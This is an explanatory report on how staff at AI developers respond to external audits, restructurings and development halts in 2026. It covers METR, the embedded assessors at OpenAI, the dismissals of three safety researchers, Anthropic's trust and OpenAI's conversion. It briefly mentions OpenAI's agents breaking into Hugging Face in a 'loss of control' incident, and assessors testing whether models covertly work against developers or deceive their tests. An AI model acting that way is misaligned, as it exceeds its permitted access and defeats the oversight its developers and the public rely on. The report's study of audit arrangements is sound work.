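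Over 11 weeks between August and October 2026, METR studied Anthropic's performance data, computing use, staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Some of the evidence came from informal Slack polls and interviews, in which employees who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. An auditor who relies on such estimates needs staff to be accurate as well as cooperative, because people can easily misjudge their own productivity.

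Anthropic used its right to redact METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The report lists which important evidence METR could and could not discuss. In an explanation reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the details could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

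METR disagreed with the company despite the redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

McCandlish also wrote that this work was separate from the embedded evaluators Anthropic had promised and should not count as fulfilling that pledge. Dario Amodei made the pledge in his essay of 12 September, and Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match it, with "employee-like access" for evaluators. OpenAI named its first four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Further details in the table come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and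 Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, with a separate test of its monitoring planned | Narrower than METR's own proposal of October |
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they may speak to |
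| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December, without payment; OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings made public |

These terms give assessors much less access than employees have. Transluce wrote that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask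 to speak to more people.

The dispute has continued since the work began. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quoted Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complaining that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training".

Some terms favour the assessors. OpenAI agreed not to withhold data from Apollo just because it is unflattering, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which could halt a release because of a finding the public never sees.

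### Why staff might resist an audit or welcome one

The risk of exposing trade secrets is the best-documented objection, but the evidence is about companies rather than individual staff. Anthropic redacted METR's report partly for commercial reasons, and OpenAI can withhold intellectual property from Apollo. Staff who own shares also have a personal reason to protect secrets. METR assesses both OpenAI and Anthropic, so an engineer at either could worry that something METR learns there will help the other, even unintentionally. OpenAI's rules for assessors include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

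OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of security risks. No employee of an AI developer has publicly opposed an audit on security grounds, but staff may well have advised management to impose such restrictions.

There is even less evidence about workload. Explaining an unfamiliar training system to six visitors for four months must take staff time, but nobody has published a measurement of how much it takes at an AI company. Hospitals offer a rough comparison, because outside assessors inspect them for accreditation. David Greenfield and Jeffrey Braithwaite reviewed 66 studies of accreditation in 2008 and found that health professionals had mixed attitudes toward it, and that some saw it as bureaucratic and time-consuming. If AI staff react similarly, some will resent the paperwork without objecting to the scrutiny itself.

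OpenAI staff now have more reason to fear blame. In November California sued the company, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An engineer who frankly describes a mistake to an auditor may now wonder whether a lawyer will read the notes. The best evidence that such fear silences people comes from aviation.

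Staff may also doubt an auditor's competence. They have some grounds for this, because METR admits relying on AI analysis and it is hard to learn a company's systems in six days. Auditors would do better work with more time and more help from staff, so an employee who withheld help because the auditors seemed uninformed would make the problem worse. No employee is on record as doing this.

Doubts about auditors' independence are better supported by evidence from another industry. Factories in Gujarat, India, used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), tested a scheme that assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. METR takes no payment from the companies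 it assesses but accepts access to their models and free use of them, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. OpenAI, like the Gujarat factories, chose its own assessors. Staff who think an audit is mainly for show have little reason to take risks by being candid.

Internal critics, by contrast, can gain an ally in external auditors. They may have raised a problem for months without effect, but a published finding from METR is much harder for management to ignore. After OpenAI dismissed two employees who had worked on the METR inquiry, the two urged the company to bring in permanent auditors. This is direct evidence that some OpenAI staff saw outside researchers as allies.

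Auditors could also protect staff from pressure to approve something unsafe. An engineer whose manager wants a favourable test result could reply that Apollo will see the raw data. This is plausible, and the study of company accounts by Holderness and colleagues supports it indirectly. But they did not ask whether monitoring made honest employees feel safer, and no AI company has published evidence that it does.

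### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed the researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face inquiry, and Balesni had also worked on it. Wang was a programme manager for safety work. In their later letter, the three credited her with coining the term "pacing", which the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* adopted.

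Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* cites a Journal report in which people familiar with the matter said OpenAI had accused the three researchers of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group, and that it had not dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns.

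Each of the three gave a different account of what OpenAI had told them:

- Korbak wrote that the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him because of how he had communicated with METR. He received no details and nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was his repeated warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).
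- Balesni wrote that OpenAI said he had talked too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking its intellectual property. He denied leaking any and called the dismissals "pretextual".
- Wang wrote that OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She replied that the company had given her access for recruiting work, and that its IT staff had not removed it when she asked.

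On 8 October they published a four-page letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that they denied leaking concerns about the Astra model to a news site and any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that they also wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. They urged the company to embed outside auditors as promised, keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and let its researchers talk openly with the wider safety field. They asked for clear rules on working with outside organisations, so that "no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

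The day before the letter was published, a research leader at OpenAI told staff in a memo that the company "strongly" agreed with these recommendations. "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns," the leader wrote, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. On 9 October OpenAI published a longer note, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reprints. In it, OpenAI's research leaders wrote that an investigation had found a serious breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". They promised to stay "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes by staff, but did not explain what the three fired researchers had done.

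Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three and cited their handling of information. The company has not disclosed what information was involved, who received it or which rules they broke. OpenAI did not tie the dismissals to METR when Forlini asked. But it told the reporter of the KJZZ story that the mishandling "went beyond" their work with an outside evaluator, which suggests this work was part of its complaint. METR declined to comment.

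Neither account is obviously false. A company may stay silent to protect former employees' privacy or to avoid a lawsuit. The three former employees have a reason to present themselves favourably, and they may not know everything the investigation found. Their open criticism of OpenAI before the dismissals fits their explanation, but it doesn't rule out that they also broke a rule.

OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, as Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported. Aschenbrenner maintains that the leak was a pretext and that the company punished him for taking security concerns to the board. His case may make staff more suspicious of OpenAI's explanation, but it is not evidence of what happened in 2026. Much better evidence would be the messages between the researchers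 and METR, the policies in force at the time, and OpenAI's treatment of other staff who made similar disclosures.

The three had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. The work continued, and METR was among the assessors OpenAI announced in November. METR's assignment is narrower than the one it had proposed, but no public evidence connects this to the dismissals.

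Staff did not resist an audit in either account. If the researchers are right, management punished employees for helping outsiders investigate, whereas if OpenAI is right, it enforced rules that allow a company to trust auditors and staff with its secrets. Staff who read only the public statements cannot tell which conversations with METR would get them fired, so they may avoid talking to METR at all.

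### Who decides what staff may tell an auditor

A small amount of fear can badly weaken an audit. Suppose 200 people work on a training run, and 10 know of a serious flaw that appears in no record. An auditor interviews 15 people picked at random, about as many as METR interviewed at Anthropic. There is about a 55% chance that at least one of them knows about the flaw. If fear for their jobs means each person who knows has only a 30% chance of mentioning it, the auditor's chance of hearing about it drops to about 20%. Interviewing 30 people would raise that chance only to about 37%. If the company picks the interviewees and leaves out the 10 who know, even by accident, the auditor has no chance of learning about the flaw from the interviews.

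OpenAI's agreement with Apollo requires Apollo's team to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance with an employee who contacts the team but is not on the approved list, NPR reports. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

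Asking OpenAI to confirm what employees have said has a legitimate purpose, because employees can be mistaken or repeat rumours. But OpenAI also learns from the request that somebody has talked. If only three people on the approved list could have known a fact, their managers may be able to guess who disclosed it.

Leaving the decision to the individual employee avoids this problem. The employee often understands the material better than a lawyer and can answer at once. Balesni did roughly this when he removed sensitive details himself. But a safety researcher may not realise that a harmless-looking figure would help a rival, and the company would bear the loss if the researcher guessed wrong. Management knows more about the company's secrets, but it also has the most to lose from an embarrassing finding.

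A company could instead let staff tell approved auditors anything relevant, and control only what the auditors publish. METR's work at Anthropic came closer to this, since Anthropic showed METR a good deal of sensitive data and redacted the report afterwards. Readers then have to rely on the auditor's account of evidence they can't see, and the company has to trust the auditor not to leak it.

This arrangement still doesn't protect an employee whose manager learns what she said. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* cites a Washington Post report that the law firm that reviewed Altman's 2023 dismissal gave staff no way to share information confidentially. Employees would have had to criticise him without that protection after he had returned as chief executive.

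Aviation has the same problem, because pilots and air traffic controllers who admit their mistakes can lose their licences. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation since 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates flying, funds the system, but NASA removes names before passing on what it learns. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident. Pilots do not need their airline's permission to report.

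Denmark introduced a similar protection for air traffic controllers, who had filed about 15 reports in a year, partly because they feared punishment and press coverage. A 2001 law protected controllers who reported within 72 hours and made it an offence to breach a report's confidentiality. In the first year of the new system, they filed more than 900 reports, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by the Global Aviation Information Network.

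The law also made reporting compulsory, so protection alone cannot explain the rise in reports. The rise also does not prove that flying became safer. The protection did not cover accidents, sabotage or negligence due to alcohol or drugs, so controllers in the most serious cases still had reason to keep quiet.

A report that two aircraft passed too close rarely contains anything a rival airline would pay for, but an account of how a model was trained might be valuable to a rival developer. An AI version of this reporting system would therefore need tighter control over who receives reports. It would also need someone to decide which disclosures deserve protection, and a company that has just had an embarrassing audit is in a poor position to judge that fairly.

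A developer could copy part of the aviation system without waiting for a law. It could promise in writing not to dismiss staff for what they tell an approved auditor in good faith, and let people outside management rule on disputed cases. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee could rule on these cases, since Transluce can already take disagreements with the company to that committee.

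## How staff respond to changes in teams, control and legal form

Unlike an audit, a restructuring may substantially change an employee's job. If a company moves engineers to new duties, they may lose work they were good at and the status that came with it. If it changes who has the final say, staff may gain or lose influence over decisions. If it changes its legal form, employees' shares may become more valuable or easier to sell. Most of the objections on record come from people who thought a restructuring would weaken safety, and few from people who complained about what they themselves would lose.

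### Engineers moved to security work

Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work in 2026, just under 3% of its staff. OpenAI made a similar change after its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to TheWrap, Greg Brockman said in November that the company had redirected 25% of its production engineers toward security around August. No total was reported, so the number of engineers redirected is unknown.

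No public account explains how either company chose these engineers, how long they stayed in their new roles or whether they could refuse. No complaint from any of them has become public. They had some reason to accept the move, since the breaches had made security urgent and the skills they learned would be useful to almost any employer. The transfers also did not affect their shares.

Staff also have reasons to dislike being moved to security work. Workers in the pyjama factory that Coch and French studied earned less while they learned a new job. A salaried engineer keeps the same pay, but someone who has spent six months tightening access controls may have little to show at a performance review that rewards product launches. The move can also leave more work for colleagues who stay behind. If 100 engineers run a company's products and 25 leave for security, the remaining 75 must each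 do a third more, unless managers cancel some of the work.

An engineer who resented the transfer could ask for an exemption, do the new job half-heartedly or wait to go back, and outsiders wouldn't notice. The companies could find out by counting how many engineers volunteered, how many asked to return early and how many resigned, and by comparing them with similar engineers who stayed in product work.

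### The end of OpenAI's Superalignment team

The 2026 transfers gave safety more people. Two years earlier, OpenAI had broken up a safety team, and its leaders left.

OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in July 2023, under Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. The company gave the team four years and promised it 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team and spread its work across other research groups. The company said this would integrate safety more deeply into its research, and later gave much the same reason for the merger of July 2026.

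Leike objected publicly. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time, that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". That month, people familiar with the team told Fortune that the team had never received close to the promised 20%, and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests.

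The 20% promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI had 100 units then and 400 a year later, 20 units would have met the promise but made up only 5% of the later total. A researcher who remembered only "20%" could feel cheated even if OpenAI had kept its promise. But if the Fortune account is right, OpenAI did not meet even this narrower commitment.

In reply, Sam Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had much more to do. John Schulman, who took over much of the alignment work, described the company more favourably when he too left for Anthropic in August 2024. He wrote that he was not leaving because of a lack of support for alignment research, and that OpenAI's leaders had been committed to investing in it. He may have wanted to part on good terms, or the company may have given the research more support after Leike's criticism.

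Leike's motives are hard to separate because he lost standing and resources when his research programme lost priority. The head of a marketing team might also resign after losing a promised budget. Within two weeks, Leike joined Anthropic to do similar research. The move shows that he wanted the work to continue, but it also restored his position. He voiced his objections and resigned, and is not known to have tried to stop the reorganisation by other means.

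OpenAI lost more safety staff when it disbanded another team, AGI Readiness, in October 2024. The team had advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for AI that matches human abilities. Its head, Miles Brundage, left, and so did Rosie Campbell, who had signed the 2023 letter to keep OpenAI together. She gave the team's closure as one of her reasons.

### OpenAI's move to a public benefit corporation

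OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it needed more money than donors would give, so it created a company in which investors and employees could earn limited returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and anything beyond the limits would go to the nonprofit, which controlled the company. Staff received profit-sharing units rather than ordinary shares.

In December 2024 the company proposed to give up both the limits and the nonprofit's control. It got only the first.

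| | Structure from 2019 | Proposal of December 2024 | Result in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who controls the business** | The nonprofit | A public benefit corporation's own board, with the nonprofit as one shareholder | The nonprofit, which appoints the corporation's directors |
| **Limits on returns** | Yes | No | No |
| **What staff hold** | Profit units | Ordinary shares | Ordinary shares |

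Staff stood to benefit from the change in two ways. It would remove the limit on what their stakes could pay, and it would give them a simpler asset that investors understand and that the company could one day list on a stock exchange. Suppose Omar, the OpenAI engineer from the earlier example, holds profit units that can pay him at most $5 million. If the same stake would be worth $8 million without the limit, he gains $3 million from the conversion. If his stake would never have reached the limit, he gains only the simpler asset. OpenAI also needed the conversion to raise money, since SoftBank could cut its planned investment if the company had not restructured by the end of 2025.

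In April 2025, twelve former employees, including Campbell and the researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Jacob Hilton, asked to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. They argued that the nonprofit's control was essential to the company's mission and that removing it would break a promise OpenAI had used to recruit them. According to the brief, Altman told an all-staff meeting in late 2020 that the nonprofit's oversight was "paramount" in putting safety and public benefit ahead of short-term profit.

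The brief also warned that a company run for its shareholders would be tempted to cut corners on safety. It said such a company would have little reason to honour the promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious project, and start helping it, if that project came close to building highly capable AI first. OpenAI replied that the nonprofit would remain. The proposal did keep the nonprofit, but only to run charitable programmes and without control of the company, so the reply did not address the main objection.

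Later that month, about ten former employees joined Nobel laureates, law professors and AI researchers in signing the open letter *Not For Private Gain*. They asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop OpenAI's conversion. The attorneys general could do this because they supervise charities in their states, and the nonprofit's control of OpenAI was a charitable asset.

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. It said it decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. Altman told employees in a letter that the company would still move to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". The attorneys general probably did more to change the plan than the former employees, since only they could block it. But the former employees supplied evidence of what the company had told its own staff,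 which outsiders could not have done.

The critics kept pressing for stronger terms. In August, more than 100 people, again including former employees, signed another letter asking OpenAI to explain what it would owe the public under the new structure. The final agreement in October gave the nonprofit's safety committee the power to halt a release, but it did not restore the limits on returns. These terms may still change. If the new structure makes a stock-market listing difficult, an expert interviewed by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to reopen the agreement.

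### Why the named objectors had mostly left

Current employees had more to lose than former employees by opposing the plan. Signing a brief on Musk's side meant helping a rival in court against their own employer, and they could have lost their jobs and unvested units. Former employees risked only what the company could still do to them, and OpenAI had promised in 2024 not to enforce the non-disparagement agreements that many of them had signed.

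From August 2025, OpenAI sent legal demands for documents to nonprofit groups that had criticised its restructuring. In October, Joshua Achiam, who then led OpenAI's work on mission alignment, wrote publicly that this did not "seem great" and that saying so was "possibly a risk to my whole career". He objected to how the company treated its critics but did not condemn the restructuring itself. If a senior employee thought such a mild remark might endanger his career, others probably kept stronger opinions to themselves.

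Factors other than fear could also explain why current staff objected so little in public. People who care most about a company's governance are more likely to leave when it disappoints them, so fewer objectors remain even if everyone can speak freely. Many current staff may have thought the new structure reasonable, or cared more about their research than about who appointed the directors. Others may have objected in meetings and been satisfied when the nonprofit kept control.

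Current staff may also have kept quiet because they would gain financially from the conversion. But this explains less of the difference between current and former staff than it might seem to, because departing staff could usually keep their vested units. Some of the twelve may therefore have opposed a plan that would have made them richer. Kokotajlo had already been willing to risk his vested units for the freedom to criticise OpenAI.

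OpenAI has not published any anonymous staff vote on the plan from early 2025. Such a vote would have helped to show whether employees kept quiet out of fear or because they agreed. If most had supported the plan anonymously, their public silence would have been a fair guide to their opinions.

### The votes needed to dissolve Anthropic's trust

OpenAI's critics wanted the company to remain under a body that could put safety before profit. Anthropic created such a body, but Anthropic's employees may be able to help remove it.

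As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must weigh the public's interests, but its directors do not answer to the public. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives this gap as the reason for creating the trust. Because the trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, the directors they choose should find it easier to accept a costly delay. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that the company's structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its "short, medium or long-term financial interests".

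*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the trust had four trustees and one empty seat in late October 2026. The trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. The commentator thezvi thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

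The table sets out who decides what, based on Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and on the NPR report that HeadTopics reprints.

| Decision | Who makes it | What employees can do |
|---|---|---|
| Electing or removing four of the seven directors | The trust | Nothing, since they have no vote |
| Electing the other three directors | The founders, through their special share | Vote any ordinary shares they own, though the founders can outvote them |
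| Dissolving the trust | All seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders | Possibly decide the result |

Suppose the trust's four directors vote to hold back a new model for two months of extra tests, and the other three want to release it. The founders could replace those three, but the trust's directors would still have a majority. To overcome it, the founders would have to dissolve the trust, which is how Roberto Tallarita thinks founders and employees could defeat the trustees.

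Any one founder who thought the tests worthwhile could stop the plan. If all seven agreed, it would still need a majority of voting shareholders, and how much employees matter depends on which shares count towards it:

- **If the founders' special share counts,** it supplies 50.1% of the votes by itself. The founders would not need the employees at all.
- **If only ordinary shares count,** founders and employees would probably fall short. The holdings that Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists for the seven founders add up to about 1.7 billion shares. Even if employees received and voted all 2.8 billion shares they have been promised, the two groups would have only about a quarter of the company's roughly 18 billion shares. Some partners' shares carry no vote, but these would have to make up half the company before the two groups had a majority.
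- **If employees' special shares, called Class E, count,** they could tip the result.

Press accounts of the prospectus do not make clear which shares count, but Tallarita's warning and thezvi's reading both fit the last possibility best. That possibility also matches an earlier report by The Information, relayed in Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), that employee shares would break ties on some corporate questions.

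If Class E shares do decide the matter, a minority of employees could hold most of the power, because votes follow the shares each person has pledged to charity. Suppose Priya joined in 2022 and has pledged 100,000 shares, while 50 recent recruits have pledged 1,000 each. She would have roughly twice as many votes as all of them together. Many early employees like her came from the AI safety community, and they seem less likely than newer colleagues to dissolve a safety body for money. They may still want a high share price to benefit their charities.

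The process would also take time, because Delaware law requires at least ten days' notice of a shareholders' meeting and a listed company must prepare and file documents for the voters. A two-month delay might be half over before anyone voted. But the founders could get their way sooner if the threat of a vote persuaded the trust's directors to give in.

A vacancy on the board could make even a threat unnecessary. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that in early October 2026 one of the trust's four board seats was empty, which left its three directors and three others, and that the chief executive could break a tie. That was before the listing, and the company planned to change its rules again. If a similar tie-breaking rule still applies, the trust must keep all its seats filled to be sure of outvoting the founders' side.

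Tallarita assumes that the trustees would want the delay and the founders would not. The trustees might instead choose directors who thought a long unilateral halt was reckless with investors' money, while the founders and many early employees wanted to continue it. The power to dissolve the trust would then protect the halt. The rule is therefore difficult to judge without knowing who will be more cautious in a future dispute. Founders and staff who hold billions of dollars in shares have a stronger financial reason than the trustees to want a release, so Tallarita's scenario is probably the more worrying.

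Anthropic does not appear to have answered Tallarita publicly, and it declined to comment for a Reuters story on its governance, carried by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The filing's general reason for planning for the loss of the trust's special share, as quoted in that story, is to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Directors would still have to follow the public-benefit provisions if the share passed to someone not committed to the mission.

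Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explained that a supermajority of shareholders could at that time change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent, as "a kind of failsafe" that protected shareholders. The required supermajority would grow as the technology became more powerful. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

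If the rule that NPR describes has replaced the older one, outside investors would no longer be able to remove the trust without the founders' support. But the founders would need fewer other shareholders to join them, which would leave the trustees more exposed to a revolt inside the company.

### Objecting to the cost and objecting to the danger

An employee may oppose a restructuring because they lose something by it or because they think it harms safety. When both reasons apply, it is hard to tell how much each one mattered. Leike, for example, lost computing power that he needed both for his research and for his standing in the company. Anthropic's founders also had mixed reasons for leaving OpenAI. Former employees told Nolan that the main reason was distrust of OpenAI's leaders on safety, but that personal conflicts between Altman and Dario Amodei also played a part.

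Staff's motives are easier to infer when safety conflicts with their own interests. The transfers to security work inconvenienced engineers and should have improved safety, and no public protest followed. This suggests that staff will accept some inconvenience for safety, but the evidence is weak because nobody knows how many objected privately. OpenAI's December 2024 plan offered financial gains to anyone who held its units, but would have weakened the nonprofit's oversight. Former employees who still held units and opposed the plan were arguing against their own financial interest, so their motive was more likely concern for safety or for OpenAI's promises.

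What objectors ask for can also help managers tell personal worries from safety concerns. An engineer who mainly fears for her career may accept a transfer if her manager promises to count security work towards promotion. The twelve former OpenAI employees, by contrast, asked for the nonprofit to keep control, which would bring them no money. Managers could first offer to remove any personal disadvantage a change would bring. If an employee still objects, managers should look harder at whether the change makes the company less safe.

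## How the ease of changing jobs strengthens or weakens safety measures

Employees who can easily find another job can press for caution, or refuse work they consider unsafe, without risking their livelihoods. But the same freedom lets those who dislike a halt take their skills to a company that is still training models.

In the earlier model, speaking up carried a personal cost of $20,000 for Lena, so she kept quiet about a halt worth between $160,000 and $560,000 to her. A standing offer from another company makes dismissal less frightening. If the offer cuts that cost to $5,000 and nothing else changes, she stays silent only when the halt is worth between $310,000 and $410,000 to her. The offer makes her more willing both to oppose a halt she thinks pointless and to support one she thinks necessary.

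### Skills that a rival would pay for

Gary Becker's *Human Capital* (1964) distinguishes general skills, which make a worker more productive at many companies, from firm-specific skills, which mainly help the company where she learned them. Suppose Lena's work is worth $1.5 million a year to her employer, and $500,000 of that comes from knowing its internal software. Her work would at first be worth only about $1 million a year to a rival. If her employer pays her $1.2 million, a rival that matched her salary would lose money until she learned the rival's systems.

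A researcher who can train very large models has general skills in Becker's sense, but only a handful of companies have enough computing power to use them. Someone who tests models for deception could also work for a nonprofit such as METR, a university or a government institute, usually for much less money. Accountants and recruiters can work almost anywhere, but a developer can replace them more easily, so losing them matters less. Staff have the most leverage when rivals want them and their employer would struggle to replace them. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, attributes the influence of a few elite researchers to this scarcity.

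In *Can They Take It With Them?* (2008), Boris Groysberg, Linda-Eling Lee and Ashish Nanda found that highly ranked Wall Street analysts performed worse immediately after changing employers, and that the decline lasted at least five years. The drop was largest for analysts who moved alone or went to a weaker firm, while those who joined a stronger firm showed no significant decline. If AI researchers are similar, one who left alone for a weaker developer would be less useful there than at their previous employer, while a team that moved together to a better-equipped developer might lose little. Microsoft's 2023 offer to hire all of OpenAI's staff would have kept the teams together.

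### When one company halts and its rival does not

Suppose two companies employ 1,000 equally productive researchers each, and nobody else does this kind of research. If one company halts alone and all its staff stay, joint research falls by 50%. If 100 of them move to the rival, 1,100 people are still at work and joint research falls by 45%. When m researchers move, the fall is

50% × (1 − m/1,000).

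| Researchers who move | Researchers at work if one company halts | Fall in research if one company halts | Fall in research if both halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 50% | 100% |
| 100 | 1,100 | 45% | 100% |
| 300 | 1,300 | 35% | 100% |
| 500 | 1,500 | 25% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 0% | 100% |

A coordinated halt removes the reason to move, because researchers who change companies still cannot resume the work. Managers also no longer have to fear that a halt will drive away their best people. But the halt has to cover every company that could use those researchers' skills. Suppose three companies have 1,000 researchers each, and two of them halt. Research falls by about 67% if everyone stays, and by 60% if 200 people move from the halted companies to the third.

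A short halt could do lasting damage to the company that orders it. If 100 of its 1,000 researchers move to a rival of the same size, the two companies' combined research returns to its old level once work resumes, but the cautious company has 900 researchers and the rival has 1,100. A chief executive who expects this may shorten the halt or never order it, so the ease of changing jobs can weaken a safety measure even if nobody resigns.

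The example leaves out computing power, which newcomers need before they can do much. Suppose the rival's computing power stays fixed and its output rises with the square root of its number of researchers. An extra 100 people then raise its output by about 5%, and the two companies' combined research falls by 47.6% instead of 45%. If 500 people move, it falls by 39% instead of 25%. The rival's output could rise further if it rented the computers the halted company had stopped using.

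Researchers also differ in productivity, and the 100 who leave might include the few who contribute most. They would probably be the people who most disliked the halt, so the 900 who stayed would be more cautious on average, while the rival would become less cautious. The example also leaves out how risky the research is. If the rival takes fewer precautions, each experiment that moves there may add more risk than it did before.

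Developers would risk breaking American competition law if they tried to stop these moves by agreeing not to hire one another's staff during a halt. Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe paid $415 million in 2015 to settle a claim that they had agreed not to recruit each other's employees. A government-backed halt that applied to every developer would also stop these moves, without holding down anyone's pay.

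The halts of 2026 were mostly too short to make changing jobs worthwhile, so they are weak evidence of how many researchers a year-long halt would drive away. Google DeepMind offers a rough comparison. Current and former staff told Fortune (2026) about delayed models, departures and tension inside the laboratory, and the magazine reported that chief scientist Jeff Dean and several other prominent researchers were leaving. As far as is known, safety did not cause those delays, but researchers frustrated by slow progress may not care much about the reason for it.

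### Non-compete clauses and visas

California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, has refused to enforce most non-compete clauses since 1872. A state law in force since 2024 extends the ban to contracts signed elsewhere. A researcher in San Francisco can therefore leave one developer on Friday and start at another on Monday, but she cannot take confidential methods with her. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied its secrets before taking a job at OpenAI.

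Staff face stricter noncompete rules in Britain, where Google DeepMind has its main laboratory. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* describes clauses that keep staff from joining rivals for months, and up to a year of "garden leave", when the employer pays them not to work, for some senior researchers. A former employee called a year "forever in AI" and asked who would want to sign a researcher who could not start for that long. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director, complained publicly about the restrictions.

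British law sets no maximum length for a non-compete clause and does not require the employer to pay while it lasts, according to Mondaq's *Government Announces Plans To Limit Non-competes In New Legislation*. Courts can refuse to enforce a clause that goes further than the employer's legitimate interests require. On 9 October 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the government would limit these clauses, after founders of technology start-ups complained that they blocked hiring. In the Budget of 17 November, the government promised legislation across the whole economy, with details in early 2027. A&O Shearman's *Budget 2026* (2026) notes that the government has not chosen between a ban, a cap on length and a salary threshold, or decided whether the change will apply to existing clauses.

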